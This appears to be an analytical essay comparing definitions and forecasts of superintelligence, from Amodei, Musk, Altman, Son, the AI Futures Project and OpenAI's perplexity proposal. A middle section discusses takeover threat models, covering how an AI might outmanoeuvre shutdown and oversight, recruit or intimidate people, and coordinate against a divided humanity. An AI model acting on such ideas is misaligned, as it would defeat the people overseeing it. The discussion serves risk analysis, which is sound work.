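The best-known organisational image comes from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI", finding it imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype, and prefers "powerful AI". The main parts of the definition are:

- *Ability:* the AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
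- *Tools:* it can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
- *Independence:* it can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
- *Copies and speed:* the computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The "country" refers to the millions of copies of the AI. Amodei requires the AI to surpass individual humans, and does not specify an organisation that the copies must outperform.

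The definition still implies 10 million person-years of work every year, from one million copies running at ten times human speed. If the work could be divided perfectly, the copies would finish the 300,000 person-years in DeepMind's illustration in about 11 days.

Amodei expects much smaller gains in actual results, because experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and human habits change slowly. In biology, Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress, and that many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. According to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, Amodei's essay envisions a century of scientific progress in about a decade. That is the same tenfold speed-up that Genewein and colleagues require.

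Amodei has since used the phrase "country of geniuses" for different levels of ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated the original definition and then imagined a literal country of 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", who could take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else took. He asked how a national security adviser should respond to this country, so the comparison is between countries. In a recording transcribed by CEO Interviews, he instead described the country of geniuses as agents "more capable than most humans at most things" that can coordinate at superhuman speed, a description an agent could meet without being a genius at anything.

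Amodei (2026) still used both "powerful AI" and "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, and considered such AI likely to arrive if scaling laws held for another year or two. Readers disagree on how to classify it. Arena Magazine comments that others might call it AGI or even artificial superintelligence. In personal notes on superintelligence, Lockwood treats it as Anthropic's name for superintelligence and says that, like the Turing test, it is easy to define but hard to assess.

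Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (first posted in November 2023, last revised in March 2025) treats something like Amodei's country of geniuses as a minimum. It describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans can". As a "bare baseline", it suggests many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with excellent coordination. A footnote there refers to Amodei's country.

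### Ability and output

These definitions combine comparisons of ability and output. *Ability* is the difficulty of the problems a system can solve given plenty of time. *Output* is how much work of a given standard it completes in a year. Copying an AI always raises its potential output but may not raise its ability.

| Wording | Ability required | Output required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genewein and colleagues | Better than the best individual or group on virtually all tasks | The group's work in a tenth of the time or less |
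| OpenAI, 2023 | Above expert skill in most domains | Equal to one of the largest corporations |
| Altman, 2025 | Better at AI research than OpenAI's team, and better at running the company than Altman | None stated |
| Amodei, 2024 | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Keep the Future Human | Feats that no group of humans can perform | None stated, but greater speed may be enough |

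The last row contains a conflict. Aguirre also defines superintelligence as "outperforming collective human expertise", and allows the advantage to be in generality, quality, speed or other measures. An AI that was only faster would meet this definition, but a group of people could do the same work given more time. The AI would not have performed any feat that humans cannot, unless the time limit is part of the feat.

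Suppose a company builds an AI that is exactly as good as a competent expert in every field, and runs 200,000 copies of it at human speed. Together, the copies produce as much as a corporation with 200,000 expert employees, so the system meets OpenAI's condition on output. It fails OpenAI's condition on skill because no copy is better than a competent expert. It also fails Amodei's definition because no copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

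The DeepMind definition gives a less clear result. At human speed, the copies do 200,000 person-years of work in a year, too little to match the 30,000 experts. At ten times human speed, they do 2 million and can also finish long chains of reasoning in time. They would then probably outperform the group in the illustration, although each copy is only as good as a member of that group. However, the footnote makes one exceptional person the baseline on any task where that person does better than a whole field of competent experts, and the copies may never reach that level.

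Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies of a model does not make any individual copy more intelligent. But they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to the step from AGI to ASI.

Whether they are right depends on why groups of people succeed. They name two main factors: working in parallel, which copies can clearly do, and combining diverse specialists. They say it is an open question how much copies of the same language model can benefit from the second, even if each copy starts with different instructions.

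The huge population of Bostrom's MegaEarth includes so many scientists of Newton's calibre only because people differ in ability. A million copies of one model are all equally able, so making more of them doesn't produce a more able one.

Copies can still benefit from luck. If each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, about 100 in a million copies will find it, and a proof checker can pick out the correct attempts. But if the model lacks an idea that the proof requires, every copy will fail for the same reason, however many there are. Copying therefore helps most on problems that the model can occasionally solve and whose answers are easy to check.

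Genewein and colleagues mention two AI achievements that illustrate the difference between output and ability. In one, AI converted Bun, a software project with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A team of programmers could have done this eventually, so it is mainly evidence of output. In the other, AI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down in finite time. Mathematicians had not managed to prove this, so it is better evidence of ability.

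As computing gets cheaper, AI can come to meet a definition based on output, though not one based on ability, without getting more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A company that can just afford to match one corporation's output today could then match the output of thousands for the same money.

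### Is an organisation the right comparison?

The best argument for this baseline is that organisations do work that no individual can. Teams design chips, run clinical trials and build particle accelerators, so beating the best individual engineer doesn't show that an AI could replace an engineering company. People would also rely on organisations to supervise or resist a dangerous AI. A government deciding whether it could control a system needs to know how it compares with the government's agencies and armed forces, which is close to the question Amodei put to the national security adviser.

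One objection is that organisations may already be superintelligent. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence*, 2025). Weyl urged listeners to think of it as a collective, self-regulating system of living things and their environment, instead of a machine that acts alone. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe human intelligence as combining into "superintelligent social and organizational entities". If so, their definition requires an AI to surpass a superintelligence before it counts as one. This makes the terminology awkward but doesn't change the test, because the AI must still outperform the organisation.

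More seriously, nobody can test the definition directly. At $200,000 per expert per year, the 300,000 person-years would cost $60 billion for a single problem, and the experts would have to forget everything invented since 2010. Researchers would have to rely on history instead. If a large field worked on a problem for decades without success and an AI solves it within a year, the AI has outperformed what the field actually achieved, but not necessarily the best it could have achieved, because few fields ever put all their members on one problem, let alone coordinate them well. Even a long list of such successes would come mostly from mathematics and other subjects with clear open problems, and would be little evidence of how the AI compares with experts in management or law.

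The size of the group is also unsettled. The illustration uses tens of thousands of people, but the footnote allows a group of whatever size works best, recruited from the entire human population. For work that divides easily, such as transcribing every handwritten document in the world's archives, the best group might include almost everyone who can read.

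## Smarter than all humans combined

The largest possible human baseline is everyone alive. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, has used it in forecasts since 2024. He usually predicts that AI will first become smarter than any single person and then, a few years later, smarter than all people combined.

Some press coverage reserves "superintelligent" for the second milestone. In *Elon Musk worried about superhuman AI take over?*, a report in The News on Musk's April 2024 forecasts, a "superhuman" AI is smarter than any one human at any given task, and a "superintelligent" one is smarter than all humans put together. By that usage, an AI at the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale would be superhuman but not yet superintelligent.

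### Musk's two dates

Musk posted the first version of this prediction on X on 13 March 2024. He wrote that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it "is probably smarter than all humans combined". Modern Ghana's *‘AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029’* quotes the post.

A month later, in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Musk put the first milestone at around the end of 2025. For the second, he guessed that the total "sort of sentient compute of AI" would exceed all humans in five years. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) gives the full passage. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing power, but "sentient compute" has no standard meaning. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* suggested that it "may refer to AI thinking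 and acting independently".

At an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, Musk talked about what AI could do rather than how smart it was. He expected AI to be able to do anything a human can do within a year or two, and said that doing "what all humans can do combined" would probably take another three years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*).

On the All-In podcast in September 2025, Musk said AI might be "smarter than any single human at anything as soon as next year", and later probably "smarter than the sum of all humans". The quotations come from The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025), which garbles the second date, but Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025) gives it as 2030. The words "at anything" make the first milestone harder, because AI has to beat the best person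 at each task to reach it.

Musk repeated the 2030 date on another podcast, Moonshots, saying he was "confident" of it, as Fortune (2026) reported in mid-January. He was less definite at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January. According to the Forum's transcript, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 and would be so "no later than next year", and that by 2030 or 2031 it would probably be "smarter than all of humanity collectively". Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026), published the same day, quotes him as saying "definitely by next year", leaves out 2031 and changes "collectively" to "combined".

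Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in around five years. On 31 August, he wrote on X that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level, meaning any work that doesn't require "shaping atoms".

| Date of forecast | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | 2025 | By 2029 |
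| April 2024 | End of 2025 | About 2029 |
| October 2024 | 2025 or 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| September 2025 | 2026 | About 2030 |
| January 2026 (Davos) | End of 2026, or 2027 | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | No date | About 2031 |
| August 2026 | End of 2027 (digital tasks) | No date |

Both dates slipped by about two years in under two and a half years. The second milestone was five years away in April 2024 and still roughly five years away in July 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, accuses Musk of quietly replacing 2025 with 2027 for the first milestone, and says he twice offered to bet Musk $1 million but got no reply.

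Marcus treats Musk's forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026 as the same prediction. This is a little unfair, because an AI could be smarter than any one person overall and still lose to someone at a few digital tasks. It is fairer to compare the August 2026 forecast with Musk's forecast of September 2025, which already covered "anything". The 2025 forecast gave 2026 as the earliest date, and the 2026 forecast gave the end of 2027, for digital tasks only.

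The gap between the two milestones has stayed at three to five years, while the dates have changed more. Musk clearly regards the milestones as separate events, but he has not said how anyone would measure either. The closest he came was on the All-In podcast, where he offered a rule of thumb that ten times as much compute might double an AI's intelligence, taking it from an IQ of 100 to 200. That doesn't help measure the second milestone, because IQ scores rank people against one another and can't be added up.

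### Altman's "intellectual capacity"

Sam Altman gave an earlier date for something similar. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that by the end of 2028 "more of the world's intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he also said that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". Outlook Business reports that, as evidence of the pace, he cited AI's progress from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics.

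Altman's remark describes data centres holding more than half of the world's intellectual capacity. The AI in them would have to exceed all human brains combined, plus any AI running on phones and laptops. That is at least as demanding as exceeding all humans, and Altman's date is two or three years before Musk's.

Altman did not define intellectual capacity or say that passing the halfway point would amount to superintelligence. His total covers all the world's data centres, so it could pass the halfway point without any one company's AI coming close to it. In the same speech he warned against centralising the technology. That warning fits his remark about capacity, because a few companies would control much of the capacity in data centres, while the rest would be spread across eight billion people.

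### Three meanings of "combined"

"Smarter than all humans combined" can mean at least three things:

- *The sum:* all the thinking done by AI exceeds all the thinking done by people.
- *Coordinated humanity:* AI outperforms the best that everyone alive could achieve by working together.
- *One by one:* AI outperforms each person separately.

The last meaning is again the best human at each task. A girl can be taller than all her classmates in this sense without being taller than all of them standing on one another's shoulders. The word "combined" should rule this meaning out, but it is easily lost. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) quotes Musk's phrase "the sum of human intelligence" in full, but anyone who reads only the headline could take "human intelligence" to mean one person's intelligence.

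A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose the world has ten people, who can each attempt one problem a day. Nine can solve problems up to difficulty 5, and the tenth can solve problems up to difficulty 9. Each copy of an AI also attempts one problem a day.

| AI | Exceeds the sum? | Beats coordinated humanity? | Beats each person one by one? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 copies, up to difficulty 6 | Yes | No | No |
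| 1 copy, up to difficulty 9.5 | No | No | Yes |
| 20 copies, up to difficulty 9.5 | Yes | Depends on teamwork | Yes |

The 20 weaker copies do twice as much thinking as the ten people, but none of them can solve a problem of difficulty 9, which the best of the ten people can. The single strong copy can solve anything that any one person can, but if ten problems need solving today, it can attempt only one, while the people can attempt all ten.

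The third AI has both the numbers and the ability. Whether it beats coordinated humanity depends on whether the ten people can solve problems harder than 9.5 by pooling their different skills. Genewein and colleagues make this comparison with collectives of experts, and here it is extended to everyone.

The sum of human thinking hours looks easy to exceed. About 8 billion people are awake for 16 hours a day, and software can run for 24, so 5.3 billion copies at human speed would match all of humanity's waking hours. At a hundred times human speed, 53 million copies would be enough. If each data centre ran a million copies at that speed, which is the top speed Amodei gives for his "country of geniuses", just over fifty data centres could do it. The copies would only need to be as capable as an average person, because the sum counts everyone's hours equally.

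An hour of Einstein's thinking could count for more than an ordinary hour, but someone would have to choose its weight. If one hour of a great physicist's work equals a thousand ordinary hours, a thousand ordinary copies can replace the physicist in the total, even if they would never have come up with relativity. Any finite weight has this problem, because adding enough copies always makes up the difference.

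### Which meaning Musk seems to have in mind

Musk's words mostly suggest that he means the sum of all human intelligence. On the All-In podcast, he said that human intelligence had grown as the population increased and people stored more information, and that it would now level off and then decline as birth rates fell. That makes sense if human intelligence is a total, in which case a shrinking population makes the milestone easier to reach even if AI stays the same. In an interview published on 1 December 2026, covered by Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*, Musk said that even trillions of people could not compete with the amount of digital intelligence that was possible.

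In April 2024, Musk said that the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months. At tenfold a year, it would grow 100,000-fold in five years, so AI would have had to match 80,000 people in 2024 to match 8 billion in 2029. At tenfold every nine months, it would have had to match only about 1,700. Neither figure is absurd, but there is no agreed way to convert computing hardware into a number of people, so neither can be checked against the AI that existed in 2024.

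The calculation works only if the extra hardware runs more copies. Under Musk's rule of thumb, each doubling of intelligence needs ten times as much compute. Making a single AI as intelligent as 8 billion people would take about 33 doublings, and therefore 10^33 times the original compute, or 33 years of tenfold annual growth. Running 8 billion copies takes only 8 billion times as much compute as running one.

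Elsewhere Musk seems to mean more than a sum. His phrases "what all humans can do combined" (Riyadh) and "collectively" (Davos) both fit coordinated humanity better. In the July 2026 interview he moved from one meaning to the other. According to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he forecast that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence and went on, "So there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", except perhaps being human. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the 20 weaker copies exceed the sum and still can't solve a problem of difficulty 9.

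### Why control depends on everyone

People concerned about AI safety have a practical reason for comparing AI with humanity as a whole rather than with the best individuals. An AI system that tried to seize power would face governments, armies, security researchers and the engineers who can cut off a data centre's electricity. Human control would depend on whether the AI could defeat all of them acting together.

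Some writers on AI safety use the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is vastly smarter than humanity as a whole. They distinguish it from a moderate superintelligence, which is smarter than any individual but could still lose to a well-organised group. On this view, people could build a moderate superintelligence and survive, because a group can restrict what it can access, check its work and shut it down.

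None of those precautions would be reliable against an overwhelming superintelligence, which could anticipate them. Designers can notice and correct small flaws in a weak system's goals, but a system that can outmanoeuvre everyone can pursue a slightly wrong goal to an extreme. To keep up, people might have to increase their own intelligence by a similar amount, or use weaker, carefully supervised AI systems to guard the rest of the world.

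Musk also links the gap in intelligence to control. In July, The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked him whether humans would no longer be in control in ten years. He thought humans were unlikely to still be in control, because it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of humans.

The comparison with chimpanzees supports using coordinated humanity as the baseline, rather than the sum of all human thinking. Even if there were so many chimpanzees that their brains together did more thinking than all human brains, they still couldn't plan a war or run a power station, and people would still be in charge. Likewise, a larger total alone would not put AI in control. AI systems would have to be able to act together in ways that people could not stop.

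A moderate superintelligence can still be dangerous. Given enough chips, or the ability to steal them, it might build an overwhelming one within months or years. Large numbers of moderate systems might also gain power gradually, by being useful and steering decisions so that people rely on them more each year. The two kinds of superintelligence call for different precautions. People can still keep a moderate one away from the computing power it would need to build an overwhelming one, but once an AI exists that nobody can control, it is probably too late.

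### Humanity has never acted as one

One objection is that humanity isn't coordinated. Countries compete, companies hide problems from regulators, and some people would probably side with the AI because they expected to profit or thought it was right. An AI would only have to defeat the opposition that people managed to organise. Many conquerors were not vastly more intelligent than the people they ruled. They recruited some people and frightened many of the others, and an AI could try both.

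Let C be the strength of a perfectly coordinated humanity, and let f be the fraction of it that people actually mobilise. An AI of strength A wins when

A > f × C.

If people mobilise only a tenth of their potential strength, an AI with just over a tenth of humanity's total could outmatch them. This simplifies strength to a single number, but it shows how late a warning would come if it were issued only once AI surpassed all of humanity.

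Defenders of the baseline can reply that once A exceeds C, no amount of cooperation is enough. Below that point, people can still defend themselves by raising f, for example by agreeing in advance who may shut down which data centres. So the baseline works as a limit that nobody should cross without being sure the AI is safe, but it is a poor guide to when the danger starts.

Musk has suggested one way to raise f. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he proposes that leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, get a week or two to inspect one another's latest models before release and report any risks to Washington and Beijing. According to Ingham, Musk thinks competitors would do this better than government officials, who lack the technical knowledge. The inspections would help only if the companies reported problems honestly and the two governments acted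 on them.

AI systems may also fail to cooperate, which the totals used by Musk and Altman ignore. Those totals include systems owned by rival companies in rival countries. If A is the strength of all AI systems working together and e is the fraction that actually does so, the AI side wins when

e × A > f × C.

Knowing that AI has passed "all humans combined" is not enough to predict who would win a conflict, because the outcome also depends on how much of each side's strength is united. If half of AI's strength is united but only a tenth of humanity's, AI needs only a fifth of humanity's total strength to win. If the fractions are reversed, it needs five times humanity's total. Copies of a single model that share the same goals might cooperate very well, while systems built by competitors might report one another.

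Some people prefer to talk about "takeover-capable AI" instead of comparing intelligence. The term names the danger directly, and it covers an AI that takes over through speed, persuasion or access to weapons without being smarter than humanity. But whether it applies depends on the world as well as the AI. If every government and company fixed its computer security, an AI might stop being takeover-capable without changing. A regulator deciding which systems to restrict would want to consider the world's defences, but a forecaster asked when superintelligence will arrive would then have to predict those defences too.

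## Multiples of human intelligence and other measures of distance

Masayoshi Son, founder and CEO of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, measures AI in multiples of one person's intelligence, whereas Musk compares it with increasing numbers of people. At SoftBank's annual meeting on 21 June 2024, Son predicted that AI would be "one to 10 times smarter than humans" by 2030 and "10,000 times smarter" by 2035, as AI News (2024) reported. The smaller multiple was for AGI and the larger one for ASI. Robson (2024), in *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*, reports that Son expected AGI a little sooner, in three to five years, and that he expected it to be about ten times smarter than humans.

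Son has made such forecasts for years. According to Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, he expected a computer to have 1,000 times the IQ of the average human within three decades. In October 2023, he forecast a multiple of ten for 2030, according to Fortune (2023). If all these multiples are on the same scale, his multiple for superintelligence grew tenfold between 2017 and 2024, and the forecast date became 12 years earlier.

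### Which human counts as one

Reports of Son's forecasts differ on which human he uses for comparison. According to AI News, Son describes AGI as equivalent to a human "genius", up to 10 times as capable as an average person. In Fortune (2024), he describes ASI as 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person on the planet. Republic World's *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*, on a speech Son gave in Riyadh, makes the comparison with "a human brain" and doesn't specify whose.

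| Account | AI | Multiple | Human who counts as one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressman | Computers by about 2047 | 1,000 | The average human, by IQ |
| AI News | AGI | Up to 10 | An average person |
| Fortune, 2024 | ASI | 10,000 | The most intelligent person |
| Republic World | ASI | 10,000 | Not specified |

If a genius is worth 10 average people, the ASI is worth either 10,000 average people or 100,000. This tenfold difference matters for dates, although defenders of the phrase can reply that the AI is far beyond everyone either way. Going from 10 times in 2030 to 10,000 times in 2035 means growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate another factor of ten would take about 20 months.

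The multiple can't be a simple head count. Ten thousand average people are fewer than the 30,000 experts in Google DeepMind's illustration, and a data centre running a million copies of an AI as capable as an average person would exceed Son's threshold a hundredfold. Son seems to mean that a single system would be qualitatively better. Robson reports that Son wants a large multiple because people would need to change how they live only if AI were massively smarter than they are. That is a sensible reason to require a large margin, though it doesn't explain what the multiple measures. Morris and colleagues' Level 5 doesn't meet this requirement because it accepts any lead.

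### Why a multiple needs a true zero

Dividing one Celsius or Fahrenheit temperature by another doesn't show how many times hotter it is, because each scale's zero was chosen by convention. A day at 20 degrees Celsius seems twice as hot as a day at 10, but in Fahrenheit the same days are at 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of only 1.36. On the Kelvin scale, where zero is the lowest temperature possible, the warmer day is about 3.5 percent hotter.

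Multiples of length, weight and Kelvin temperature make sense because zero on each scale means none of the quantity being measured. For example, 10 kilograms is twice as heavy as 5 kilograms, whatever unit is used. Calling an AI 10,000 times smarter than a person would require a scale on which zero means no intelligence and equal steps represent equal amounts of it.

IQ scores can't show how many times as intelligent one person is as another. Test designers convert a person's rank in a population into a score, with the average set at 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. Someone who does better than about 98 percent of people gets 130. If the designers had instead set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same person would get 700. That person would be 1.3 times as intelligent as average on the first scale and 1.4 times on the second. If the average were set at 0,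 an above-average score couldn't be expressed as a multiple of it.

Son's 2017 forecast, read literally, was for a computer with an IQ of 100,000. The top-ranked person among 8 billion would score about 195, so a score of 100,000 doesn't correspond to a rank in any population that has ever existed.

Some quantities related to intelligence do have a true zero, such as the number of tasks a system finishes in an hour or the cost of each task. Bostrom describes a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one, so four years of work take about three and a half hours. Son uses the same number, but in Bostrom's example it has a definite meaning, though only as a measure of speed.

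Even Musk's rule of thumb, that ten times the compute might double an AI's intelligence, requires such a scale. If one exists, going from 10 to 10,000 times human intelligence would take about ten doublings, which by this rule means ten tenfold increases in compute. Companies would have to increase compute about a hundredfold every year to do that between 2030 and 2035.

A scale without a true zero can still be useful if differences on it have a meaning. In games such as chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. No such rating exists for cognitive work in general, but a definition can still use differences between people as a measure of distance.

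### Twice the gap between the median and the best

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, the December 2025 successor to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, uses the most exact margin of any definition. It requires the gap between an ASI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, on virtually all cognitive tasks. The *AI 2027* milestone used the same margin but required it on every cognitive task.

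The model also has a separate milestone, "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", which only requires an AI to match the leading experts on nearly every cognitive task. Unlike the survey in Bostrom's book, the model distinguishes matching the best people from far surpassing them. The AI Futures Project cautions that its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly.

The definition compares one gap with another, so it doesn't need a true zero. If every score on a test went up by 50 points, both gaps would stay the same. The definition still needs an agreed way to measure gaps, and the choice of measure greatly affects the result.

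Suppose the median professional in some field produces 1 unit of work a day and the best produces 10. If the gap between them is measured as a difference, it is 9 units. The ASI must exceed the best professional by twice that gap, so it must produce 10 + 18 = 28 units. If the gap is measured as a ratio, it is a factor of 10. The ASI must then exceed the best professional by two factors of 10, so it must produce 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 units.

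Both answers fit the definition. In general, if m is the median professional's output and b the best person's, the ASI must reach

b + 2(b − m) = 3b − 2m

when the gap is a difference, and

b × (b/m)² = b³/m²

when it is a ratio. With the median at 1, the two requirements compare as follows.

| Best person | ASI, counting differences | ASI, counting ratios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.33 |
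| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 28 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 298 | 1,000,000 |

How the gap between people is measured hardly matters where the best are barely better than the median, but it determines what kind of system counts as a superintelligence in fields where a few people are far ahead, such as mathematics or writing bestsellers. If the gap is measured as a difference, the requirement stays below three times the best person's output, however exceptional that person is. A firm could match that by hiring two more people as good as the best, if it could find them. Reaching 100 times the best person's output by hiring would be harder.

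The choice also changes when an AI would count as superintelligent. If an AI has just matched the best person in the example, at 10 units, and its output doubles every six months, it reaches 28 units in about nine months and 1,000 in about three years and four months. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gives a 30 percent chance that ASI arrives within a year of AI fully automating a company's coding, and a 60 percent chance within three years. A reader who counts differently from Lifland could easily take these as forecasts of a different event.

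The forecasters probably have ratios in mind. In the supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland counted the gap for their superintelligent researcher in doublings, which are ratios. Ratios also work better on tests with a maximum score. Suppose the median professional gets 80 out of 100 on an exam and the best gets 98. If the gap is measured as a difference in scores, an ASI would have to score 134. If it is measured as a ratio of mistakes, the median professional makes 20 and the best makes 2, so the ASI could make at most 0.02 per exam, or one in every 5,000 questions, which is demanding but possible.

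Counting ratios, however, increases the effect of errors in b, which testers have to estimate because nobody knows who is best at most tasks. If the real best person is twice as productive as the best one they find, the requirement for ASI rises eightfold, because b is cubed. If they counted differences instead, the requirement in the example would only slightly more than double, from 28 to 58.

A third way to measure the distance is in standard deviations. The best of a million people is about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. An ASI would be three times as far above it, at 14.7, which is an IQ of roughly 320. This is far below Son's 100,000, but IQ ranks people against one another, and there are no people to rank near 320.

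### OpenAI's limit "relative to people"

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits together, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI did not propose where to set the first limit and left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

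That criticism is too harsh, because the proposal does include a candidate measure, perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had argued for it eight days earlier.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The tester repeats this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. This average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. A lower value means the model predicts the text better.

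For example, if a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities average 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average, so here it is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a vast amount of text. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a computer can store text in less space if it can guess most of what comes next. On this view, a better predictor is more intelligent, even before anyone knows what it can do.

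To support this, Pachocki published the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's internal code, which it keeps out of training. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. As they fell, the models became able to converse fluently, then to do expert-level cybersecurity work, then to produce results on open mathematical problems, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). The mathematical results began at a score of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

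A score of 0.99 means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent. A score of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 percent, but admits to not knowing what they will be.

Progress toward that range has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, the score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

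### No person on the scale

All 13 published scores belong to AI models. They show how far one model is ahead of another, but not how far any model is ahead of a person, which a limit "relative to people" would need. The comparison with IQ also fails here, because an IQ score gets its meaning from the other people who took the test, and no one has taken this test.

OpenAI could try to test some programmers by having them read unfamiliar code and give a probability for each possible next token, thousands of times in a row. Even an excellent programmer would probably do badly, because people can learn to write good code without much practice at guessing whether a colleague named a variable "count" or "total". A model could predict tokens better than every programmer and still write worse programs.

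The scale also doesn't support multiples of intelligence. It has a true zero, since a loss of 0 means predicting every token with certainty, but this marks the absence of error, not of intelligence. Halving the loss therefore doesn't double intelligence in Son's sense. A loss of 0 is also unattainable, because even a perfect reader couldn't predict everything people write.

Nobody knows how much of the loss is unavoidable in this way. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki lists this unknown floor among four challenges for the proposal. If the floor for OpenAI's sample is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes about an eighth. A limit of 0.70 could therefore be close to the lowest achievable loss or some way above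 it.

OpenAI could still relate the scale to human ability indirectly. For each ability, it could note the score at which its models first matched human experts, and treat later models as superhuman. Stanciuc's list of skills is a rough version of this. The method works only if models with the same score have roughly the same abilities, and only in hindsight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's observation that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

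### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's essay in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the essay and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The most serious is that companies measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measurement therefore does not include what the model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well.

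Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's own capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

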